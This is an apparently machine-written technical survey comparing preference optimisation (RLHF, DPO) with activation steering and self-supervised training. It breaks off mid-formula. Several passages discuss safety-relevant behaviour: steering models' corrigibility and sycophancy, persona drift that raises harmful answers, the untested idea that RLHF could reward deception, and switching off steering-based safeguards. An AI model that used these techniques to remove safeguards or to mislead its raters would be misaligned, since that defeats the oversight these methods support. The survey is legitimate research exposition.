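# Representation engineering and self-supervised training as alternatives to preference optimisation

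## How preference optimisation, steering and self-supervised training change a model

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like it more likely. Developers use these methods to turn a network that only continues text into a chat assistant with a particular manner. Two other families of methods compete with or supplement preference optimisation. Representation engineering reads or alters a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. It usually alters them by adding a fixed direction called a steering vector. Self-supervised training, in the narrow sense used here, trains a model on a signal from its own activations, its own answers or the consistency between them, without any ratings of what it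 writes.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary often contains more than 50,000 tokens, and the model assigns each one a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

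Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

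$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big( \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k) \big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, and $h'_k$ is the running total after layer $k$'s attention output is added. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total into a score for each possible next token.

This way of looking at transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all the layers use but that does no processing itself. Its vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The paper's detailed analysis covered only toy models with one or two attention layers and no MLPs, but the additive structure is part of the architecture, so it holds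 for large models too. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. This matters for steering because if an experimenter adds a vector at layer 15, every later layer computes on the altered total, as if an earlier layer had produced the addition.

A model's weights are the entries of the matrices inside its layers. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the values that the model computes for one text, at one layer and one token, and they last only as long as the run. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, changes the weights and through them the activations on every later input. Steering leaves the weights alone and replaces the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. Setting $\alpha$ to zero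 restores the original model. Researchers commonly obtain $v$ by comparing activations on contrast pairs, which are inputs that differ in one respect, such as "honest" versus "dishonest".

### RLHF in three steps

A model that has only been pretrained on web text handles conversation poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, prompted with the beginning of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with unrelated fragments about senators, internet gambling and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training (everything developers do after pretraining), answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

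Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made this kind of change famous. The standard account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps.

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
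2. Contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
3. The model from the first step wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

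The second step usually connects scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

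In the third step, the optimiser maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model in training and the model it started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Without this penalty, the model would drift towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

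Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues said that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim that it captured human values more broadly.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In the open Tülu 3 recipe, as Lambert summarises it, developers train the model on roughly a million demonstrations, then on roughly a million preference pairs, and then on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is correct. Recipes in 2026 vary widely between developers and add further stages. A released chat model therefore seldom shows the effect of preference training alone, which makes it harder to compare preference-trained models with the alternatives.

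### The DPO loss and a worked case

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result. For any reward $r$, the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

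$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But the equation can also run backwards, to give the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome term cancels. What is left is a loss that mentions no reward model at all:

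$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before DPO began. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, $\sigma$ is the logistic function again, and the logarithms are natural. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over all pairs.

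For a single pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the two models start out identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the other by 3, the preferred answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the other falls to about a twentieth of its earlier probability. The expression in the large brackets becomes $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, the loss falls to 0.474. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's weight in the update depends on how wrongly the model still orders its two answers. Here that weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.38.

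The calculation uses only the gap of 5. If the preferred answer had fallen by 1 and the other by 6, the loss would still be 0.474, even though the preferred answer would be less likely than before training. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, with a larger drop for the rejected one, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to responses that are not in the training data. It is not well known how much harm this does in practice.

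The loss also doesn't depend on where in the answer the change falls. A rise of 2 across a 200-token answer could come from 0.01 on every token or from the first token alone.

### The site of the change and the source of the signal

Arguments over alternatives to preference optimisation often conflate two questions. The first is whether a method changes the prompt, the activations or the weights (the site). The second is what information determines the change (the signal).

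The site axis follows Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), who argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering should count as a way of adapting a model, alongside prompting and fine-tuning. In their view, weight changes suit behaviour that should be global and lasting, while steering suits changes that are local, conditional or temporary. They rate the methods on criteria such as generalisation, specificity and reversibility. They base these ratings on earlier literature rather than new experiments, and call them indicative.

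Most of the disputed cases use a signal from one of three sources: human or AI preferences between outputs, demonstrations of the desired output, or the model itself. Crossing the two axes gives nine combinations.

| Site | Preferences | Demonstrations | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction chosen because raters liked the resulting answers | Worked examples in the prompt | An instruction chosen because the model's answers under it agree with one another |
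| Activations | A steering vector fitted to preference pairs | A vector or small edit fitted to example answers | A steering vector from activation differences on contrast pairs |
| Weights | RLHF and DPO | Instruction tuning | Training on the model's own activations, answers or consistency |

Steering a model and training it without preference labels are separate choices. People probably treat them as one idea because DPO and the typical steering vector sit in opposite corners of the lower two rows. The DPO loss needs only the probabilities of two answers under two versions of a model. An experimenter can freeze all the weights, train only a vector $v$ at one layer, and use the unsteered model as the reference. The formula stays the same, with $v$ in place of $\theta$, and researchers have trained steering vectors on preferences in much this way. Developers also routinely change weights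 without using preferences. Instruction tuning uses demonstrations, and training with verifiable rewards uses a checking program (a source of signal outside the three columns). A loss that penalises a model for contradicting itself across two phrasings of one question would not need a rater either.

Some methods are hard to place on the signal axis. In Constitutional AI, which Srivastava and Aggarwal class as a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model critiques and revises its own outputs against written principles. The feedback comes from a model, but it is still a judgement on outputs, so the method belongs with those that use preferences. The data behind two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, is harder to classify. According to Lambert, the "chosen" answers came from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the "rejected" answers from one with 0.6 billion, so the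 size of the model that wrote an answer decided its label. DPO is the name of a loss function, and the pairs it trains on need not reflect anyone's preferences.

No one rates the model's outputs to build a contrast-pair vector, but a person still picks the words "honest" and "dishonest" and decides which way to push the model. Writers on machine learning also commonly apply "self-supervised" to ordinary pretraining, where the target is the next token of a human-written text. That usage is legitimate, but it refers to a different training signal from the one discussed here.

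### Four senses of "deep"

Critics of preference optimisation often call its effects shallow. *LIMA* made a similar claim about alignment in its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong, because base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn long chains of reasoning and then score higher across a range of reasoning tests. His example is evidence against the idea that all post-training is superficial, but it is weaker evidence about preference optimisation, because the models were trained on a verifiable reward rather than on preferences. "Depth" also has at least four meanings in this debate, and each needs its own test.

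Depth can mean that the underlying computation has changed. Any weight update changes some computation, so the useful question is whether training altered the process that produces a behaviour or left it in place and added something small on top. To test this, an experimenter can run the trained model, replace one component's activations with those the base model computes on the same text, and check whether the trained behaviour disappears. Correlations are not enough, since information can be present in the activations without affecting the output. Even a successful intervention may not reveal the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues note that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the whole of how the model represents refusal, as other, undetected structures may have the same effect.

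In a second sense, depth is a matter of how far into a response the change reaches. The test feeds the same prompt and the same partial answer to the trained model and the base model, and measures the divergence between their next-token distributions at position 1, position 2 and so on:

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

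Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. If $D_t$ is large for the first few tokens and close to zero afterwards, training has changed how answers begin and little else. $D_t$ has to be measured separately because the DPO loss is the same for both cases in the 200-token example.

A third meaning is transfer to new situations. A model that has learned from thousands of comparisons to put accuracy above flattery may do so in general, or only for the kinds of request in the training data. Testing it on new examples of the same kinds would not show which. A better test uses value conflicts that were absent from training, such as accuracy against a promise of confidentiality. The expected resolution needs to be fixed in advance, because almost any answer to a hard conflict can look principled after the fact.

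The fourth consideration is persistence. To test whether a change to the weights persists, researchers can train the model further on something unrelated and check whether the behaviour survives. For a steering vector, the test is to remove the vector. Ostermann and colleagues count the ease of undoing a change as a merit. It is useful to an operator who wants to switch a behaviour off, but a defect for anyone worried that a later user will switch off a safeguard.

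A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A vector added at every token can influence the whole answer but have no effect once the operator removes it. Fine-tuning might change only the opening of each reply, even if that change lasts through months of further training.

### Three positions

One group of researchers would change representations directly. They hold that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and that acting on such a direction is more precise than training on comparisons between answers that differ in many respects at once. It is also easy to adjust and reverse. A second group cares mainly about where the training signal comes from. Ratings record what raters approve of, raters make mistakes, and a model trained to score well can learn to exploit those mistakes, so this group would rather draw the signal from the model's own activations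 or from the consistency of its answers. A third group would keep preference data. Lambert, for example, argues that comparisons convey qualities that are hard to write down, apply to whole responses, and include examples of what to avoid. In his reading of the literature, attempts to do without RLHF and related methods have repeatedly fallen short. The second and third groups disagree about the source of the signal, while the first group's view concerns where to change the model and is compatible with either side.

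## Steering vectors and the case for changing activations directly

Most of the evidence for changing representations directly comes from experiments with steering vectors. In nearly all of these experiments, a researcher computes a direction from the model's activations on contrast pairs, then adds it to the activations while the model writes an answer. This doesn't require gradient descent, the repeated small weight adjustments of ordinary training, although some researchers do train their vectors, for instance on preference pairs.

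### Computing and adding a steering vector

To compute a steering vector, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) first built contrast pairs from multiple-choice questions in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. One question is whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. The researchers append the letter for "yes" to one copy of the question and the letter for "no" to another, then subtract the activations at one letter from those at the other. Because the two texts differ in a single token, most of the question's contribution cancels. The result still mixes the difference between consenting and refusing with the difference between "A" and "B". If consent is option A in half the questions and option B in the rest, the letter difference has opposite signs in the two halves and averages out.

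The researcher also has to choose a layer and a token position at which to record activations. Many use the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from there. Others average over every token of a response. The simplest direction is then the difference between two means:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Here $\mu_{+}$ is the average activation recorded with the trait, and $\mu_{-}$ is the average recorded without it. Suppose activations had only three entries, and the mean was (2, 1, 0) for honest inputs and (0, 1, 1) for dishonest ones. The steering vector is then $v = (2, 0, -1)$. Its middle entry is zero because the two means are equal there. Adding $v$ at strength 0.5 changes the activation (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0, −1) = (2, 1, 0.5). The activation's dot product with $v$, a rough measure of how much of the trait is present, rises from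 1 to 3.5.

Some researchers instead use the first principal component, the direction along which a set of points varies most. On raw activations, it can miss the trait. For example, if the honest examples are (2, 3, 0) and (2, −1, 0), and their dishonest partners are (0, 3, 1) and (0, −1, 1), the means are the same as before. But the middle entry now varies most, perhaps because it tracks the topic, and the first principal component of the four points is (0, 1, 0). Subtracting within pairs removes this variation, since both differences equal (2, 0, −1). In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) therefore run the analysis on differences, and for behaviours such as lying they flip the sign of every other one. Without the flip, the analysis would remove what the differences share, because it starts by subtracting their average.

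The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone still has to determine which end corresponds to honesty. Zou and colleagues call their procedure unsupervised and find the direction without labels, but in one experiment they used 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes five ways of finding the vector: the two above, linear regression, logistic regression and the Recursive Feature Machine described below. Like *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), it rescales the vector to length 1. Not every paper does this, so a strength setting from one paper means little in another. In the toy case, $v$ has length 2.24, so a strength of 0.5 moves the activation by 1.12, but after rescaling it would move it by only 0.5. *Mechanisms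 of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies whether models can detect concepts that researchers inject into their activations, uses a strength of 4 on unscaled vectors whose average length is 4,664.

No theory gives the right layer or strength, so researchers try a range of both. When the strength is too high, the text deteriorates. *Steering Awareness* (2025) places its vectors about two-thirds of the way through each of six models, for example at layer 54 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller of their two models. Because they chose the layer by its effect on the held-out test questions, chance may have inflated their reported figures, though probably not by much, since different behaviours peaked at similar layers.

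### Four methods from 2023

Four papers from 2023 established this procedure for language models. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) appeared in June, and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) appeared in August. Zou and colleagues followed in October and Panickssery and colleagues in December. The methods differ mainly in how much data they use to compute a vector and where in the model they apply it.

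| Paper | Method | Data for the vector | Where the vector acts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Inference-time intervention | Labelled true and false answers, 5,918 in all | Selected attention heads, at each generated token | LLaMA-7B, Alpaca, Vicuna |
| Turner and colleagues | Activation addition | One pair of short prompts | Residual stream at one layer, at a few token positions | GPT-2-XL, OPT, LLaMA-3 |
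| Zou and colleagues | Representation engineering | Typically 5 to 128 examples, mostly unlabelled | One or more layers, by addition, amplification or removal | Llama 2 Chat and others |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Contrastive activation addition | Multiple-choice questions with paired answers | Residual stream at one layer, at every token after the prompt | Llama 2 Chat, 7B and 13B |

The attention part of each layer has several heads that work in parallel. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, on the output of each head in LLaMA-7B to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers then shifted the outputs of only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their preferred setting. They shifted each head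 along the mean difference between its outputs for true and false answers.

The intervention raised the main TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of answers judged true by the share judged informative, since a model could otherwise score perfectly by declining to comment. The gain was much smaller on the benchmark's multiple-choice version, where Alpaca rose from 27.8% to 31.9%. This version checks whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. The intervention may therefore have changed which answers the model generates more than how it ranks true and false statements.

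Turner and colleagues showed that a steering vector can be made from a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered continuations mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering. The effect was smaller for less concrete targets. On a standard set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, a vector lowered the average toxicity score of OPT from 0.134 to 0.112 and that of LLaMA-3 from 0.114 to 0.108, and OPT's text became noticeably less fluent. Panickssery and colleagues described the method as inconsistent across behaviours and sensitive to the prompt, and used hundreds of pairs to average out the noise of a single pair.

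Zou and colleagues gave the field its name and distinguished reading a representation, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, from controlling it. In their reading experiments, they scored TruthfulQA's candidate answers by projecting activations onto a truthfulness direction. Accuracy averaged 57% to 61% across three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, depending on the examples used to derive the direction, compared with 32% when they chose the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. In their control experiments, they report that increasing honesty raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

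They also remove a vector by subtracting the activation's component along it. In the toy case, this turns (1, 1, 1) into (0.6, 1, 1.2), whose dot product with $v$ is zero. They found a fixed vector less effective than a difference recomputed for each input from two contrasting prompts, but recomputing the difference requires extra computation every time the model runs.

Panickssery and colleagues applied the method to models that had already gone through RLHF, and to behaviours closer to the concerns of AI safety. In the larger Llama 2 Chat model, the average probability of answers showing corrigibility (a willingness to let people correct or modify the system) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. Their results for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, don't fully support their claim that the method works consistently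 for all seven behaviours they tested. The sycophancy score fell from 0.63 to 0.56 when they subtracted the vector, but it also fell, to 0.60, when they added it. Because both models had already been through preference training, the results show steering as an addition to RLHF rather than a replacement for it.

### Concept vectors from Recursive Feature Machines

Later work kept the additive step but used different methods to find the direction. The most widely reported example is *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026. An earlier version, *Aggregate and conquer* by Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), gives the algorithm.

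It starts from prompts that carry a label, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. As few as 64 prompts are enough, and they need not come in pairs. At each layer the researchers fit a kernel machine, which predicts the label of a new activation by comparing it with the activations in the training set and giving the closest ones the most weight. The distance between activations $x$ and $z$ is $\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}$, where $M$ is a matrix that sets how much each direction counts. At first $M$ is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. The researchers then compute the gradient of the fitted predictor $f$ at each of the $n$ training activations $a_i$, which is the direction in which the predicted label rises fastest, and replace $M$ with

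$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(a_i)\, \nabla f(a_i)^\top$$

The researchers refit the predictor with the new distances, recompute $M$, and repeat. Directions that affect the prediction gain weight with each round. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final matrix, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive overall. A gradient and its negative contribute the same term to $M$, so the vector's sign is lost here too, but they can restore it from the labels. To steer the model, they add each layer's vector to that layer's activations at every token.

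In the *Science* study, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to more than 500 concepts, including fears, moods, expert roles and favourite places. They report in the abstract that newer and larger models were easier to steer, and that predictors built on activations detected hallucinated and toxic content more accurately than models that judge the text itself.

On HaluEval, a test of whether answers contain invented facts, the full method in *Aggregate and conquer* reached 93.8% using the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while GPT-4o reached 65.2% from a prompt. Plain logistic regression on the same activations, also combined across layers, reached 93.5%, which suggests that nearly all of the advantage over GPT-4o on this test came from access to activations and labelled examples. The new algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine, helped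 more when the researchers applied directions learned from question answering to a broader set of texts. With a single layer, it then scored 82.0% and logistic regression 71.0%.

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the study's authors, told MIT News that models contain concepts they do not actively expose, and that the method can activate them in ways prompting cannot. Turner and colleagues had similarly conjectured that a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have everything it needs for eloquent mathematics, yet assign such prose so low a probability that no prompt produces it. This is plausible but hard to establish, because a failed search over prompts does not prove that no prompt would work.

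A fixed steering vector shifts activations in the same direction whatever the user has written. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* lists adapting the method to specific inputs as one of the next steps.

### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

Activation capping changes an activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method in a study of the default character of chat models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) had already described ways to monitor and control single character traits.

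Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five instructions to play the part, which gave 1,200 answers. A second model judged which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those. They did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In all three, the main axis of variation ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the model's default character lay near the professional end.

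The Assistant Axis is a mean difference, like the vector in the toy case. It is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the fully played roles. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. Qwen, for instance, answered as an economist born in São Paulo. Models also moved along the axis without steering. They stayed near the assistant end when simulated users wanted help with code or writing, and drifted away when users described emotional troubles or pressed the models about their own nature. The further a model had drifted in one turn, the more likely it was to give a harmful answer in the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

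Capping sets a minimum for the position on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the dot product of the activation with the axis, and $\tau$ is the threshold. If the dot product is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If it is below $\tau$ and $v$ has length 1, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise the dot product to $\tau$. In the toy case, rescaling $v$ to length 1 gives about (0.89, 0, −0.45), and the activation (1, 1, 1) has a dot product of 0.45 with it. With a threshold of 1, capping moves that activation to about (1.49, 1, 0.75). It doesn't change (2, 1, 0.5), whose dot product is already 1.57.

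Lu and colleagues tested capping on 8 neighbouring layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama, with 1,100 prompts that use a persona to draw out harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and threshold that gave the best balance of safety and ability, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

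Lu and colleagues describe capping as an intervention for activations that leave their normal range. But the threshold that worked best was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. A good share of ordinary activations must fall below that average, so capping at this threshold changes them too.

### The premises behind the case for steering

Advocates of representation engineering combine results like these into an argument with four premises.

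1. Models represent high-level traits, such as honesty, as directions in activation space.
2. When a shift along a direction changes behaviour, that is causal evidence that the direction matters to the behaviour.
3. Such shifts are cheap, adjustable and reversible.
4. Training on outputs can make answers look right without changing the computation that produces them.

Advocates of steering vectors conclude that a developer who wants a model to have some trait should directly change the model's internal representation of that trait, rather than only rewarding answers that display it.

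The claim about directions has experimental support. Li and colleagues compared several directions in LLaMA-7B, each at its own best strength. A random direction moved TruthfulQA's main score from 30.5% to 31.2%, while the mean difference moved it to 42.3%, so disturbing the model is not enough to produce the effect. But the same paper found that a second probe, at right angles to the first, still separated true from false answers better than chance, so truth takes up more than one direction in the attention heads it probed. Directions for different concepts also overlap. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the cosine similarity between pairs of concept vectors averages close to zero, but its standard deviation is 0.28, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in a space of that size. Steering along one concept will therefore often move the activation along others, which weakens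 the claim that steering is precise.

Steering experiments give causal evidence because the researcher changes the activation and the behaviour follows. They show that the added vector can produce the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce it. Zou and colleagues describe further tests, in which researchers remove the activity along the direction to see whether the behaviour suffers, then restore it to see whether the behaviour recovers. Their own experiments are mostly correlational or steering experiments. Success at reading a trait isn't a substitute for these tests either. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the direction the probe had learned for telling true from false raised the score only to 34.8%, well below the score reached with the mean difference.

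The best-supported part of the argument is that steering vectors take little compute and are adjustable and reversible. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. *Steering Awareness* reports that extracting vectors for 500 concepts took about half an hour per model. Both methods take little compute at this scale, however. Adjustment works only within limits. Li and colleagues found that the combined score first rises with strength and then falls, as the model increasingly declines to comment. Steering is reversible when it leaves the weights unchanged. Li and colleagues point out that a developer can instead write their shift, which is a constant, into the model's bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output) and release the result as an ordinary edited model.

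Researchers in this area mostly assume that training can fix a model's outputs while leaving the underlying computation unchanged. Li and colleagues argue that RLHF trains a model to please an annotator, so deception could be the best strategy, but they did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of base and chat models. Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors in the base version of Llama 2 and found that they also steered the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from chat models and added it to their base versions, which then described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training evidently builds on directions formed in pretraining. It could still have changed how later layers use them, and neither experiment separates the effect of preference optimisation from the rest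 of post-training. The concern about judging a model by its outputs also applies to steering, because these researchers evaluated their steered models largely by the text they produced, often with another language model as the judge.

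## Training internal representations without preference labels

Most of the steering vectors described above come from arithmetic on activations, which gives a direction that separates honest inputs from dishonest ones. The arithmetic doesn't ensure that moving along this direction will change the model's answers. Researchers can instead use gradient descent to change the model until its activations meet a chosen condition, without anyone rating its answers. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, trained small language models this way so that one setting makes them more honest and the opposite setting makes them less honest. Clark released the preprint in January and revised it in May.

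Clark argues that a method for steering models too capable for people to supervise reliably needs three properties. It should work on internal representations, because a model can produce outputs people approve of through a process they wouldn't. It should be self-supervised, because people can't label what they can't evaluate and a model can game labels. Its effects should also transfer to situations not seen in training. Earlier methods lack at least one of these properties. Contrast-consistent search, for example, needs no labels and looks for truth-like directions in a model's representations by requiring its answers to a claim and its negation to be consistent, but it doesn't change the model.

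### The AntiPaSTO contrast pairs and loss

AntiPaSTO trains on contrast pairs that stop before the answer. One prompt begins "You are honest" and the other "You are dishonest", and both continue with the same text, such as a question about the capital of France. At the last token, the two activations are about 95% the same. Clark reasons that if the model would go on to write "Paris" after one prompt and "Berlin" after the other, the remaining difference must contain whatever determines which answer it gives. This assumes that the relevant information is in the last token's activation. But attention also reads earlier positions, so the word "dishonest" could still affect the answer directly. Clark acknowledges the assumption and lists the neglect of earlier tokens as a limitation.

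Let $d$ be the activation for the honest prompt minus the activation for the dishonest one, before any training. The trained component, called an adapter, has a strength $\alpha$. Let $\delta_+$ be the change in that difference when $\alpha = +1$, and $\delta_-$ the change when $\alpha = -1$. Training pushes down the quantity

$$a = \cos(\delta_+, d)\,\cos(\delta_-, d)\; c$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $c$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller when the changes fall outside a chosen subspace of about eight dimensions. That subspace contains directions that distinguish the two prompts, that the adapter can influence, and that carry information the middle layers compute but later layers drop.

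In the toy case from the previous section, $d$ was (2, 0, −1). Suppose that at $\alpha = +1$ the difference grows to (3, 0, −1.5), and that at $\alpha = -1$ it shrinks to (1, 0, −0.5). Then $\delta_+$ is (1, 0, −0.5), $\delta_-$ is (−1, 0, 0.5), and the product of the cosines is −1, the lowest possible value. If the difference had grown at both settings, the product would be +1.

This objective differs from learning a better steering vector. A fixed vector added at the layer where the loss is computed shifts the representations of both prompts by the same amount, so their difference stays at $d$ and both $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ are zero. The loss trains the adapter to exaggerate the distinction between honest and dishonest prompts at one setting and to reduce it at the other. The loss alone doesn't determine how the model will answer a question that mentions neither word.

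The loss is combined with two constraints on the model's outputs. The coherence constraint limits how far the next-token distribution can move from the original model's. Clark measures this by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The limit for each token is $0.3\sqrt{H + 0.1}$, where $H$ is the entropy (uncertainty) of the original distribution. This is about 0.09 when the original model is certain of the next token and about 0.43 when the entropy is 2, so the adapter can change the probabilities more where the original model was less certain.

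The ordering constraint measures the log-probability of the honest text minus that of the dishonest text. Relative to the original model, this gap has to rise at one setting of $\alpha$ and fall at the other. The change in the gap, multiplied by $\beta$, is the expression in the large brackets of the DPO loss. DPO specifies which text should gain, whereas this constraint allows either order and stops affecting training once the gaps at the two settings lie on opposite sides of the original model's gap. AntiPaSTO therefore relies on outputs more than its first requirement suggests. In its defence, Clark argues that the loss on activations drives the learning and the output terms act only as barriers.

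### Rotating and rescaling weight matrices

The adapter changes weights, so AntiPaSTO belongs in the bottom row of the table of sites and signals, although an operator can adjust it like a steering vector. It acts on the matrices whose outputs go directly into the residual stream. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes such a matrix as $U S V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are output directions, and $S$ lists how strongly the matrix converts each input direction into its output direction. The adapter replaces the matrix with

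$$W'(\alpha) = U\,(S + \alpha\,\Delta S)\,R(\alpha)\,V^\top + W_{\mathrm{res}}$$

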